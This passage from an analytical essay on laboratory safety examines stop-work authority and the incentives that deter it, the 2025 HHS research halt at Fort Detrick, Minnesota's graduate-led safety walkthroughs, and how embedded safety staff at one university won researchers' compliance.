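Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found similar problems in ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether someone stops work depends on the circumstances as well as on that person's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, workers worried about how others would react, whether anyone would believe them and whether their jobs were secure. Support from managers and teammates made it easier to stop, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason.

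The two studies looked at different kinds of stop, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether policies help. People in a focus group on stopping unsafe work are likely to recall the times when it was difficult, while an observer in the passenger seat also sees the stops that nobody would bother to remember. A policy helps someone who has to justify a stop, which the water crews did not have to do. A graduate student who interrupts a PI's experiment is probably in a position more like that of the gas workers.

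A policy can also make stopping harder if it requires too much procedure. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis at Lund University, draws on interviews with six people with experience of hazardous industries in western Canada. Greenshields concludes that formal stops become counterproductive because of the bureaucracy that follows and the possibility of a reprimand. Workers instead made things safer by quietly warning each other, though the company's reporting system might treat even a friendly warning as a near miss. Six interviews cannot establish that informal warnings work better in general, and a quiet warning is less likely to work on a superior than on a friend. Still, the finding suggests that people would try to avoid SLAC's 22-step procedure.

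Even people with a legal right to stop work meet resistance. Wrangborg surveyed safety representatives for the Swedish transport workers' union in March 2025, and 683 of 1,187 replied. Eighteen per cent said their employer had hindered their safety work, and another 15 per cent said this happened sometimes. In written comments, some described reprisals, and one believed that managers were trying to get them dismissed. Most respondents (83 per cent) rated their colleagues' support as good. The question about hindrance covered all their safety work, not only stops, and representatives with more to complain about may have been more likely to reply.

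These representatives have the backing of a union and a statute, which many junior researchers lack. In focus groups for Arbetsmiljöverket, union participants said that insecure employment discouraged people from becoming representatives, because others might see them as troublemakers. Postdoctoral researchers, who typically work on short contracts, are in a similar position.

One remedy is to train people to be more assertive, as airlines have tried to do for decades. Havinga and colleagues note that some courses made people more willing to challenge superiors during training exercises, but that researchers have not found that this kind of crew training improves safety overall. Perhaps this is because the training doesn't change the consequences of speaking up.

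### Who pays for a stop

A sensible person might decide not to stop work that ought to stop, as in this made-up example. Five people share a laboratory, and one of them, a postdoctoral researcher, notices that the centrifuge is worn. Suppose using it today has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, in which the five would lose 1,000 working days to injuries and repairs, spread evenly among them. The expected loss is 10 days (0.01 × 1,000), or 2 days each.

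Stopping would ruin the postdoctoral researcher's samples, which took 4 days to prepare, but it would spare the laboratory as a whole an expected loss of 10 days, for a net gain of 6. The researcher who calls the stop would avoid an expected loss of only 2 days and bear the whole 4-day loss of the samples, ending up 2 days worse off. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the PI takes offence and writes a poor reference, which would set the researcher back 50 days, the researcher's expected net loss rises by 5 days to 7.

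In general, suppose that *n* people share an expected loss *L* equally, that a stop costs *c* days of delay, and that the caller expects to lose another *r* days to retaliation. The laboratory gains from the stop if *L* > *c*, but the caller gains only if *L*/*n* > *c* + *r*. With the numbers above, the risk of an accident has to reach these levels before a stop is worthwhile:

| Whose interest, and who pays | Risk of an accident above which a stop pays |
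|---|---|
| The laboratory as a whole | 0.4% |
| The caller, who bears the delay and may face retaliation | 4.5% |
| The caller, who bears the delay but is safe from retaliation | 2% |
| The caller, if all five share the delay and nobody retaliates | 0.4% |

Protection from retaliation only partly aligns the caller's interests with the laboratory's. They match fully only when others share the burden of the delay, for example by helping to prepare new samples. This reasoning assumes that the researcher is entirely selfish, which most people are not. But concern for others can also discourage a stop, as it did among the water crews who worried about making work for their colleagues.

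The best-known attempt to make it easier for an individual to stop work is the andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, which summons a team leader to help. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches a set point, the line stops. The cord is mainly for catching defects in cars, but it also addresses several of the deterrents in the example. Pulling it begins as a request for help rather than an accusation, someone who can act on the problem arrives at once, and the whole line shares any delay.

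Greenshields includes the cord among the schemes that have become symbols of giving workers authority, and argues that such schemes often work differently in practice from how companies describe them. A laboratory could easily copy the cord, but it would be harder to get a PI to treat a ruined week as the group's loss rather than one person's mistake. A department could help by paying for the replacement materials or extending a student's deadline.

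In the United States, federal law protects workers from retaliation when they refuse dangerous work, but according to Safety+Health, they do not have the same protection when they stop someone else's work. An American researcher who halts a colleague's experiment therefore depends more on the employer's policy for protection.

### The halt at Fort Detrick

A stop ordered from above avoids most of these problems, because the person who orders it does not need a reference from the PI. On April 29, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) halted all research at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The facility, part of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, studies viruses such as Ebola and Lassa at Biosafety Level 4, the highest level of containment.

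*HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*, a Fox News report (Schemmel, 2025), describes unusual grounds for the halt. It quotes an anonymous HHS official who said that a researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel and had since lost the job. HHS put the facility's director on leave, and the official said that she had not reported the incident promptly. The official also blamed the Biden administration for the laboratory's poor safety culture, so this account is not neutral. An HHS spokesman said on the record that the pause would last "until we can correct the safety culture at this facility".

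Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate committee that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola in the incident and that the FBI was investigating, according to *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (Office of Congresswoman Elfreth, 2025). Elfreth and other Maryland lawmakers objected that every day without research weakened the country's readiness for biological threats.

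Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the halt cost, but a letter from three of the Maryland lawmakers gives some idea of its scale. The Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) published the letter in March 2026, nearly eleven months after the halt began. The facility had 168 staff before the halt, and the lawmakers asked what had happened to them, the laboratory's animals and the suspended research. They also asked when HHS had officially lifted the halt and whether any safety procedures had changed. By then NIH had moved the facility to a different division. WFMD, a local radio station, described it at the time as "largely inactive".

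There was one faint sign of renewed activity. In February, a biosafety committee approved registrations for work with coronaviruses and monkeypox virus, according to minutes from NIH (2026). NIH says the committee also oversees the Fort Detrick facility. But the approvals do not show that anyone had started the work.

An earlier halt at Fort Detrick was shorter. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, stopped work at a separate Army laboratory there in July 2019, and the restrictions were gone by the end of March 2020, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020).

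The 2025 halt stayed in force, which a technician who stops work can't count on, but it had other weaknesses. The letter dates the incident to March 10, seven weeks before HHS acted. If HHS acted as soon as it found out, as it said, the people with the power to stop the work took that long to learn of the danger. The halt also stopped everyone's research, although only one person had allegedly damaged a colleague's equipment and that person had already lost the job. Such a broad halt could be justified if the whole laboratory's safety culture was bad, but "safety culture" is vague, so it is harder to tell when it has been corrected than when a fume hood has been repaired.

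### Whether stop-work policies shift the blame

Some safety specialists worry that stop-work authority makes workers responsible for dangers that their employers created. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager who supports such policies, warned in Safety+Health that they can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers should not assign unsafe work.

Havinga and colleagues describe how many companies ask workers to sign a pledge to stop work when they see unsafe conditions. The pledge turns a permission into a duty, so after an accident the company can hold workers to account for not stopping. In a laboratory, a PI might give a student an old centrifuge and a deadline. If the rotor breaks, an investigator could ask why the student didn't stop, since everyone has the authority to. The University of Michigan's policy has some of this problem because it gives students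 more duty than authority.

Defenders can reply that employers keep their legal duties when workers gain a right to stop work. Taking the right away would also leave the student with the same centrifuge and one fewer way to avoid using it. Bertolet's own view is that stop-work authority should be a backstop, and that frequent use points to a larger problem in the workplace. Frequent stops looked healthy at the water utility, which seems to conflict with this view, but those crews were mostly matching jobs to equipment. Bertolet is surely right about workplaces where people keep having to stop work because of the same broken fume hood.

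The objection is persuasive against a duty to stop work but much weaker against a right to stop. An employer can protect people who stop work without punishing those who don't, except perhaps those who knowingly endanger others. After an accident, investigators could first ask why the hazard was there and who could have removed it, which in a university will often be the PI or the facilities office. They could then ask what the student would have lost by stopping. If stopping would have spoiled a thesis chapter and angered a supervisor, the student's signed pledge explains very little about the accident.

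## Safety representatives drawn from the researchers

A safety representative is a graduate student, postdoctoral researcher or technician who looks after safety in the laboratory where they also do research. A student who would not dare to halt a PI's experiment might still mention an old centrifuge to a representative at the next bench. American universities usually call the role "laboratory safety officer" or "laboratory safety coordinator", so it is easily confused with the roles of biosafety officers and EHS coordinators, whose profession is safety.

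The duties are mostly small and regular. According to the University of Minnesota Joint Safety Team, a representative checks the eyewash stations every week, looks at whether people wear protective equipment and store chemicals properly, restocks the first-aid and spill kits, and keeps the training records. The University of Illinois' *Roles and Responsibilities* also requires chemistry representatives to hold a group meeting on safety once a year and pass their colleagues' questions and concerns on to the safety staff. Passing on concerns could give researchers more say over safety, while the other duties mostly save the PI and the EHS office work.

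### Who chooses the representative

Representatives' power to act when the PI disagrees with them depends largely on how they are chosen. At many American universities, the PI chooses them. According to the University of Vermont's *Laboratory Safety Officers (LSOs)*, a PI may designate a representative and decides which duties to delegate. Stanford University's *Assignment of Laboratory Safety Tasks to Laboratory Safety Coordinators* (2021) is a form on which the PI writes a name beside each task. The PI signs the form and remains responsible for all the tasks.

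A representative appointed by the PI is in effect the PI's deputy. Under the University of Michigan's policy, the head of a laboratory may delegate safety tasks but not the authority to make final decisions. A deputy who disagrees can therefore argue with the PI or go to someone outside the laboratory. Harvard University's *Lab Safety Officers* makes it part of the representative's job to report potential safety problems to the EHS office as well as to the PI.

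UC Santa Barbara's *Laboratory Safety Coordinator* (2024) gives coordinators authority to stop any work that could lead to an injury or an unsafe situation, which is broader than the imminent-danger rule at most of the national laboratories. But the PI delegates the coordinator's duties, and a coordinator who can't get lab members to cooperate is supposed to ask the PI for support. The guide has no procedure for a coordinator who stops work that the PI wants to continue. A graduate student serving as coordinator seems to have a good deal of authority on paper over the PI's experiments, but to depend on the PI for help in using it.

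At some universities, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have formed laboratory safety teams that cover one or two departments. These volunteers have no more authority over a PI than other safety representatives do, and often they already are representatives, because teams recruit from those whom PIs have appointed. With a team, though, nobody has to complain alone. A department head may dismiss one student's complaint about inadequate waste storage, but it is harder to dismiss a team's report of the same problem in a third of the laboratories.

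Only representatives with legal rights can overrule a PI. In Sweden, they can do so until the regulator rules, unless they represent students. Swedish PIs have no say in choosing these representatives, so they cannot pick someone more agreeable. The drawback may be that a representative for a whole department is likely to know less about any one experiment than a member of the group does.

### How the Minnesota team works

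The best-documented researcher-led team is the Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, which covers the chemistry department and the department of chemical engineering and materials science. It began in 2012 with help from Dow Chemical. *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)* (Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik, 2020) explains that Dow scientists working on joint projects in university laboratories had been surprised by the conditions there. Minnesota already required every laboratory to have a safety representative. The two departments recruited seven volunteers from these representatives, and mentors from Dow helped them assess safety practices and attitudes. The faculty remained responsible for training, and the EHS office for compliance.

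Each research group has one or two representatives, who typically serve for one or two years. They volunteer, but the PI appoints them, according to *The Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, Twin Cities* (Bader, 2021). Many laboratories pair a junior representative with a senior one so that knowledge isn't lost when the senior one graduates. The two departments had about 90 representatives by 2022, according to *Quantitative and Qualitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution* (Adrahtas, Ramirez Lopez and colleagues, 2022).

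The team's main activity is peer inspections, or walkthroughs, which *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives* (Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Once a semester, a committee of the team puts the laboratories into groups of three or four. In one semester it groups laboratories with similar hazards, such as lasers or organic chemistry, and in the other it mixes them. The representatives then have six to eight weeks to visit each other's laboratories.

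One visitor marks each laboratory while the others look round and join the discussion. The general form has 13 items, including labelling, clutter and the age of chemical waste. Most items get a mark from 1 ("Needs Attention") to 5 ("Exemplary"), with 3 meaning "Acceptable", and the form defines each mark for each item. Visitors must justify a 4 or 5 with a comment or photograph, or the committee cuts the mark to 3.

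Representatives share the results with their PIs and groups. No one has to fix anything after a bad mark, although the team says laboratories generally follow the suggestions. Taking part earns small rewards, such as $50 towards a group activity or a shared item, and the safest laboratory in each department gets its name on a plaque.

The scheme takes little time or money. An ordinary representative attends six one-hour meetings a year and joins two walkthroughs of two to three hours each, for a total of 10 to 12 hours, plus the weekly checks. Each of the team's four committees has five members, who receive $200 a semester and lose $40 for every meeting they miss. If every post is filled and nobody misses a meeting, the stipends cost $8,000 a year. Other expenses have averaged about $1,500. The department heads agreed to pay for the team in 2015, partly because some PIs were worried about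 losing their students' research time.

### Ten years of marks

Adrahtas and colleagues analysed the marks from 19 semesters between autumn 2012 and spring 2022. On average, 51 research groups took part each time. The share of items marked "Needs Attention" dropped sharply after the first walkthrough and kept dropping each semester for two years. It then levelled off, with more faults in the autumn than in the spring in almost every year. Adrahtas and colleagues suggest that faults creep back over the summer, when new people arrive and the team is mostly inactive.

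This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the walkthroughs worked, since laboratories fix the easy faults first and newcomers keep reintroducing some of them. But the team also kept changing its marking method, and the average mark (as a percentage of the maximum) changed abruptly when it did.

| Semester | What the team changed | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | Added "Exemplary" above "Acceptable" | −9.6% |
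| Spring 2015 | Wrote detailed criteria for each mark | −8.7% |
| Autumn 2015 | Added marks of 2 and 4 | +8.9% |
| Autumn 2017 | Began to cut high marks that had no justification | −8.6% |

Scores dropped in 2013 because the marking scale changed. A laboratory that was acceptable in every respect scored 100 per cent when "Acceptable" was the top mark, but 60 per cent (3 out of 5) once the scale included "Exemplary". The share of "Needs Attention" marks roughly halved that semester, so the new scale may also account for some of the early improvement.

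Later years are even harder to compare with earlier ones. To put all the marks on one scale, Adrahtas and colleagues merged the five categories into three. They assumed that the distribution of marks had stayed the same over the decade and chose the method of merging that fitted this assumption, so the merged figures are poor evidence on whether the laboratories changed.

Turnover adds to the problem, because after a few years new representatives are judging new researchers. If the newer representatives are stricter, marks can fall while safety improves. There is also no control group, and the two departments might have improved without a team, since university leaders elsewhere were paying more attention to laboratory safety over the same decade. Most of the paper's authors come from the departments the team serves, and they accept that forms designed for internal use give only limited insight.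 A better test would have the same outside inspectors visit two similar departments, one with a team and one without.

The pandemic allowed a rough comparison of self-marking with marking by peers. The team cancelled the spring 2020 walkthroughs, and for the next two semesters representatives marked their own laboratories. When peers resumed marking in autumn 2021, the share of marks below "Acceptable" was double that of the previous semester. The average mark fell to 69.4 per cent, the lowest in the team's history. By spring 2022 it had recovered to 78.0 per cent, close to the 79.9 per cent of autumn 2019.

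People who mark their own laboratory may be lenient or may stop noticing faults in a room they use every day, and they can fix a fault before recording it. But laboratories were emptier during the pandemic, which probably meant fewer faults, and autumn marks are usually lower. The university's professional inspectors, who had never marked their own laboratories, also found more unacceptable items in 2022 than in 2019, so some of the deterioration was probably real.

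On half of the items, more than a fifth of laboratories failed the professionals' inspections. In the students' autumn 2021 walkthroughs, that many failed on only one item, the age of chemical waste. Adrahtas and colleagues suspect that the students did not recognise some faults, although both groups found the worst problems in storage, labelling and waste. The students were stricter on at least one point, marking laboratories down for keeping waste longer than 90 days until they relaxed this rule to match the EHS office's. Laboratories have to fix any faults the professionals find, and report the repairs online.

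### Whether people speak up

The team also surveys the two departments. Since autumn 2013 it has asked people what would prevent them from talking to a lab mate about an unsafe practice. The most common answer every semester was that they would say something. The most common reasons for keeping quiet were seniority and a belief that the practice was not too dangerous.

Adrahtas and colleagues conclude that more researchers would now speak up, but their evidence is weak. They point to four semesters between autumn 2017 and spring 2020 when the share who said they would, or already had, was more than one standard deviation above its long-run average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one result in six is that far above the average, so we would expect three such semesters in 18 by chance. The four high semesters are close together, which might mean something, but the share has been below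 average since the pandemic began. The question is also about lab mates, so the answers do not show whether anyone would challenge a PI.

Neither the walkthroughs nor the survey covers how researchers plan their experiments, and that gap mattered in December 2020, when a Minnesota chemist ran a familiar type of reaction with new ingredients. The chemist had used other ingredients at a similar scale without trouble, but this reaction detonated after half an hour. The chemist, who was not wearing a lab coat, suffered cuts and burns. A representative at the next bench might have noticed the missing coat, but a form about labels and waste would not have revealed the mistaken assumption about the reaction. In the discussion that Bader published, a team member said that there was "definitely a sense of failure" afterwards. For months the team could not tell the representatives anything about the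 accident, which angered many of them.

### Teams at other universities

Martin and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 16 active teams, nearly all in chemistry or closely related departments. Many teams had started with help from a long-term employee who wanted the team to survive, most often someone from the EHS office. Others avoided the EHS office, which some students saw as "the police". Most projects cost tens or hundreds of dollars, but one university paid a final-year student as much as a teaching assistant to manage the team.

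Not all such programmes are run by the researchers. At Notre Dame, a chemistry professor devised the programme and directs it with the department's assistant chair, according to McCool in *Changing the Culture*.

The teams' most common difficulty was recruiting people, followed by limited support from faculty, poor organisation and a feeling of having little effect. Several teams had set up systems for reporting near misses, but students did not use them, even though it was clear from casual conversation that near misses were happening. Many teams said that students feared retaliation. Anonymous forms did not help much, because students thought that the details would identify them.

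The interviews do not show whether teams make laboratories safer. The teams mostly judged an event by whether it took place and how many people came. Martin and colleagues interviewed only active teams and mention others that had gone dormant, so even these mixed findings are probably too favourable. According to Adrahtas and colleagues, at least nine other universities organise some form of peer walkthrough, but none had published its results. The Minnesota data also do not include injuries, which researchers have counted in some studies of elected representatives in other workplaces.

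### Depending on the PI for a degree

The main objection to the role is that a representative depends on the PI for a degree or a reference and, in many laboratories, for the safety job too. Martin's *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)* (2021), a record of an online discussion of the interview study, includes similar accounts from people who have done the job. One participant wrote that representatives at the University of Connecticut who took the role seriously found it extremely frustrating because they had so little support in their own laboratories. Another explained that at the University of North Carolina any support comes mostly from the faculty member who chose the representative.

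This matters even when a PI threatens no one. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) quotes a student who said that "time is thesis", meaning that the more students produce, the sooner they graduate. An afternoon spent sorting chemical waste takes time away from research. One participant in Martin's discussion pointed out that new students do not know enough to spot the problems, and that by the time they do, they are rushing to finish their theses.

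Donaghy, Oronova and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Student Laboratory Safety Officer Programs to Strengthen Academic Safety Culture*, recommend clearly defined responsibilities and good communication between representatives, PIs, the EHS office and department administrators. They also call support from faculty and students fundamental to success. They are surely right, so representatives are likely to be weakest in the laboratories that most need them, where the PI has no interest in safety.

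Supporters of the role reply that the representative is there when people take off their goggles, while an inspector may visit once a year. Students may also tell another student what they would hide from the EHS office. One participant in Martin's discussion found that a single non-student could dominate a student group, and that students turned out to know much more about the problems once "the adults" had left the room.

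This seems right about everyday habits. If a lab mate keeps forgetting gloves, a reminder from the representative may be enough, and nobody's career is at stake. The professionals found more in the Minnesota walkthroughs, but those were scheduled visits to someone else's laboratory, so the data neither support nor undermine the point about everyday habits.

The reply is much less convincing when the danger comes from something the PI wants. Suppose a PI tells a student to leave a risky reaction running unattended overnight. The representative can raise the objection with the PI, who is also their own supervisor, or report the plan to the EHS office. In a laboratory of six people, the PI could probably guess who had reported it. A team can raise the general issue of overnight work with the department head, but probably not before that evening.

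One remedy is to give PIs a reason to want an active representative. In Martin's discussion, a participant apparently from Texas Tech University wrote that faculty there must describe in their evaluations what they have done to improve safety. The participant also wrote that the university had started a $25,000 annual prize for departments with a strong or improving safety culture. Faculty at another university resisted a similar proposal because they thought comparing laboratories with different hazards would be unfair.

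Minnesota's walkthroughs offer another partial remedy. The student who marks a laboratory comes from a different one and does not need a reference from its PI, which may be the design's most useful feature for the representative's independence. But the PI can ignore the marks. The university could require PIs to fix the faults that peers find, as it already does for those found by its professional inspectors. Students might then mark more gently, since a low mark would make trouble for a fellow student whose group may soon inspect the marker's own laboratory.

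## Safety professionals who work inside laboratories and departments

An embedded safety professional works among researchers but is employed to do safety work. Unlike a safety representative, this person does not depend on the PI for a degree or a reference. Embedded professionals also see the laboratory on ordinary days, not just when it has prepared for an annual inspection.

Few laboratories have their own safety professional. At Eastern University, radiation specialists from the central safety staff visited laboratories every week or two, and the EHS coordinators covered whole departments. Neither group had more right to give orders than other safety staff, so their experience helps to show whether being present in laboratories and departments gives people power that formal authority does not.

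### Two safety groups in the same 71 laboratories

Huising compared Eastern's health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, with its biosafety officers. The two groups had similar mandates and qualifications. Most of the staff had a master's degree, and all held or were working towards an accreditation that requires at least six years' experience. Huising spent five days a week with them for four months, then returned several days a month for almost two years. The comparison covers only the laboratories the two groups shared, so the same researchers dealt with both.

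The groups differed in which tasks they kept. Biosafety officers reviewed planned experiments, trained researchers and inspected each laboratory once a year. During inspections, they dealt mostly with one designated contact. They left a contractor to collect needles and broken glass, the facilities department to maintain the eyewash stations, and laboratories to sterilise their own waste.

Health physicists did the same advisory work, but they also delivered supplies, calibrated Geiger counters, tested floors and sinks for contamination and took away the waste. These chores brought them into each laboratory, unannounced, two or three times a month. Huising calls them "scut work", a hospital term for menial tasks that less qualified staff could do. The two groups' duties differed because the people who set them up, in 1949 and 1977, had different preferences.

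For decades it seemed not to matter. Then Eastern hired managers to build its new safety management system, and researchers' complaints began to reach them. Researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' practices, and the health physicists settled all seven in the laboratory. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 went to managers. Some of the grievances were almost identical:

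| Grievance | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Licences take several weeks | Settled in the laboratory | Settled in the laboratory |
| How to dispose of contaminated needles and glass | Settled in the laboratory | Managers gave the task to the health physicists |
| Why laboratory doors must stay closed | Settled in the laboratory | Eastern dropped the rule |

The biosafety officers lost much of their control over their own work because of the complaints. Managers made them write down the advice they had previously tailored to each laboratory, and departments then used these written procedures to oversee the work themselves. The health physicists kept control of everything to do with radiation and got more staff and money for taking on the needles.

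### How the health physicists got researchers to comply

The health physicists knew what went on in the laboratories. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years looked for tension among researchers, which could mean they were close to publishing or to a major discovery. "These are the labs you have to watch," he said, because people in that state make mistakes. The health physicists also knew which researchers had slept through the training, which ones needed a threat, and which ones only needed teasing in front of colleagues.

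The biosafety officers kept up with research by reading journals and the laboratories' web pages, so they learned the science but little about the daily work. A new graduate student asked one of them how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material. This is a common problem, but the officer gave the wrong answer even after several clarifying questions.

Familiarity also helped safety staff judge how serious a fault was. A biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays went straight to the PI. The health physicists, who knew that researchers everywhere hide coffee cups and snacks in drawers, spoke to the person concerned and reacted more strongly only if it kept happening.

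The health physicists also did favours, some of which had nothing to do with radiation. When a demanding professor had to move into a smaller space during renovations, they lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators for him. In return, he gave them information about the faculty that one of them called invaluable. The most senior health physicist climbed into a vent room to change filters that were interfering with several laboratories' fume hoods, because a contractor would have taken days to come.

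At a meeting about moving several laboratories, faculty spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire expensive outsiders to move their chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took less than five minutes to promise that his group would move the radioactive material if researchers stopped using it two days beforehand. A professor later thanked him for sticking up for the laboratories, even though he had asked for this pause.

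The health physicists corrected mistakes on the spot. One of them found a contaminated needle in the ordinary rubbish, and the researcher he spoke to complained that the training had been confusing. He admitted that this might be a problem, told her to move the needles into a proper container and arranged for the whole laboratory to repeat the training within a week, and managers never heard about it. The biosafety officers reprimanded laboratories for similar mistakes in their annual inspections, and researchers who did not understand the disposal rules complained angrily to managers.

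The health physicists and the biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which is a nuisance for people carrying things in and out all day. One health physicist listened to the complaints and agreed with them, but insisted on the rule and came back over the next two days to check. Researchers could see that the health physicists struggled with the same doors when they brought in their carts. The biosafety officers did not know how unpopular the rule was until EHS coordinators asked which regulation required it. No regulation did, because the officers had made the rule on their own professional judgement. No manager had reason to ask the health physicists the same question.

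None of this gave the health physicists much status. Researchers called them a nuisance, and a professor introduced one of them to his laboratory as having come "to tell you about some bullshit". The health physicists knew that PIs could ignore them, which is partly why they put so much effort into favours.

### Whether presence was the cause

Huising's comparison is unusually well matched, but it covers only two small groups at one university. Besides visiting laboratories, the health physicists took work off researchers' hands, while the biosafety officers left researchers to sterilise and label their own waste, which gave them more to complain about. An officer who visited every fortnight only to observe would learn a lot but might not be welcome.

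The needle contractor's rounds suggest that biosafety officers can get some of the information without doing the chores, but that they earn no gratitude this way. The contractor's staff told a junior biosafety officer when they saw waste containers outside laboratories that had never put them out before, and this led him to several new laboratories working with pathogens. A senior colleague thought this was unnecessary because laboratories were supposed to register.

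The materials may also have made a difference. A Geiger counter will detect most radioactive spills, and the material decays, whereas organisms multiply and their dangers are sometimes unknown. Huising considers the known risks comparable and notes that safety groups at other universities divide the work differently, so the materials did not determine who did the chores. Still, the rules for biological waste may simply have been more confusing.

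A bigger limitation is that Huising measured complaints and the groups' control over their work rather than safety itself. Before the new system, the two approaches had produced no difference in recorded accidents. This is weak evidence that they were equally safe, because Eastern's records showed no accidents or other problems in 50 years serious enough to upset its safety arrangements, so there was almost nothing to compare. The health physicists may have made laboratories safer, or they may just have kept people happier.

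The visits seem to require modest staff time, and somebody has to collect the waste anyway. At two or three visits a month to each, 71 laboratories need about 1,700 to 2,600 visits a year. If each visit takes half an hour, that is roughly 850 to 1,300 hours, or between half and three-quarters of a full-time job.

This kind of power seems best suited to routine hazards. Knowing the mood of the laboratory won't settle a disagreement between a PI and a postdoctoral researcher about whether an altered virus will spread more easily, and an officer who has read the recent journals may be more useful. If a PI insists on leaving a risky reaction running overnight, a health physicist with a long record of favours might talk the PI out of it or offer a safer room, but could not rely on either.

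### How the EHS coordinators worked

The EHS coordinators at Eastern started with fewer advantages. They had to answer questions about rules that nobody had explained to them, and a department administrator said that "every time you can't answer a question, you lose". They also had little help from the specialists and no regular chores to bring them into laboratories.

The city required clear main corridors, but at Eastern they were lined with freezers, centrifuges and bicycles, and inspectors had discretion over what to allow. An inspector had recently emptied a building until he was satisfied with its corridors, and researchers were afraid of losing their experiments. When a coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet of clearance were required, the specialist said it depended on the corridor.

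Huising and Silbey followed more than 30 such questions and call the coordinators' way of dealing with them "relational regulation". The coordinators learned how the university's people, buildings and departments depended on each other, and used that knowledge to keep practice close to the rules while accepting that it would never match them exactly. Huising and Silbey identify four practices in the coordinators' work and illustrate them with the question of what researchers may pour down the sink.

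**Narrating the gap** means comparing notes about where practice departs from the rules. A senior administrator had set up weekly meetings for the coordinators, partly so they could complain about PIs in confidence. Within the first half hour of the first meeting, the coordinators were trying to solve problems together instead. When a researcher asked one of them about the sinks, they discovered they had all heard conflicting advice. For example, a specialist had said that some animals' blood could go down the drain once sterilised with bleach, but that bleach could not.

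**Inquiring without constraint** means asking anyone who might know, whatever their job. A coordinator's spouse told them that a 10 per cent bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. They saw researchers in the laboratories soak blood for between one and 30 minutes, and after more research they settled on 20 minutes. They also asked why some fume hoods contained little sinks. Researchers said that a system in the basement purified whatever they poured away, which one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". The specialists were reluctant to discuss the plumbing, so a coordinator asked a contact in the facilities department whether the system existed.

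**Integrating different accounts** means piecing together what each person knows. One old building had a treatment system, so researchers there could pour more down the drain than others. Some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but 40 years of renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Researchers had kept their habits when they moved to other buildings and had passed them on to younger colleagues. The specialists had tailored their advice to each building without explaining why, so it sounded contradictory.

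**Crafting pragmatic accommodations** means settling for a workable rule that comes close to what the regulations require. The coordinators pressed for a sticker above every laboratory sink. The sticker lists 11 categories of substances that may go down the drain, and researchers must bottle everything else for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would produce more waste than necessary. The coordinators agreed the list was imperfect but thought more people would follow it. They could still make exceptions, such as when a hood had a purifying drain.

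The sink case is a good argument for giving safety staff time to investigate. An inspector would probably have recorded each bad habit as one laboratory's violation and missed the common cause. The coordinators had time because the system's manual gave them only three scheduled duties: inspecting laboratories twice a year, holding an annual meeting of safety representatives and attending a monthly meeting. Huising and Silbey consider this unscheduled time necessary, along with managers who left the coordinators alone and the prospect that the EPA would return to check. A university that created the same job but filled the week with paperwork would probably get less from it.

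A few coordinators never joined the group, and some of those left within months. The approach did not win over every PI either. The coordinators whom Basbug and colleagues interviewed, apparently at the same university, still met professors who ignored their findings for years. The EPA declared Eastern compliant in the seventh year and lifted the consent decree, but it was judging the system, and nobody measured whether less hazardous waste was going down the drains.

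### How scientists adapt the rules

The coordinators could trace what researchers poured away, but they were not there every time someone decided whether to put on a lab coat. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) examined such decisions in a biomedical laboratory of about 40 people. Evans spent about two and a half days a week there for 17 months, shadowing researchers at the bench as a newcomer would. The study is about scientists rather than embedded safety staff, but it shows what such staff would find.

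Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices and sorted them by what the researchers thought was at risk: their bodies, the environment, the experiment or trust among colleagues. For the 15 practices where researchers thought all four were at risk, they expected everyone to comply every time. Some of these practices were legal requirements and others were the laboratory's own rules. For example, a postdoctoral researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven, and nobody had signed the log that regulations require. He emailed the whole laboratory, and the person responsible came forward and had to repeat the radiation training. The university and regulators use the log to track radioactive material, but here the researchers used it to hold each other to the rules.

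Researchers treated six other rules as matters of judgement. In nine cases they relied on their own techniques, such as capping tubes quickly to keep toxic vapour in. They followed the last three rules mainly for inspections. Fire rules required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, so before each annual inspection a senior scientist used a marked stick to find and remove anything piled too high. Afterwards people gradually piled things up again.

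Wearing a lab coat was also a matter of judgement. Experienced researchers put one on only for work they considered especially hazardous, so a coat warned colleagues to keep their distance. Anyone who always wore one looked like a beginner, and some were mocked for it. Evans and Silbey argue that this mixture of regulation and expert judgement makes safety practices resilient. That may be true of the radiation log, but they seem too generous about the coats. The warning works only if people go without coats the rest of the time, and the technician who died after the fire at UCLA was not wearing one.

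The study suggests that researchers are more likely to follow a rule if safety staff can show that it protects the experiment as well as the researcher. It also suggests why researchers might hide things from strangers. They often cleaned up spills themselves, because a visit from the EHS office could interrupt everyone's work and expose whoever had made the mess. They might be quicker to call someone like Eastern's health physicists, who cleaned up minor spills as a favour. But a safety officer who spent 17 months in this laboratory might also pick up its habit of laughing at people who wear lab coats.

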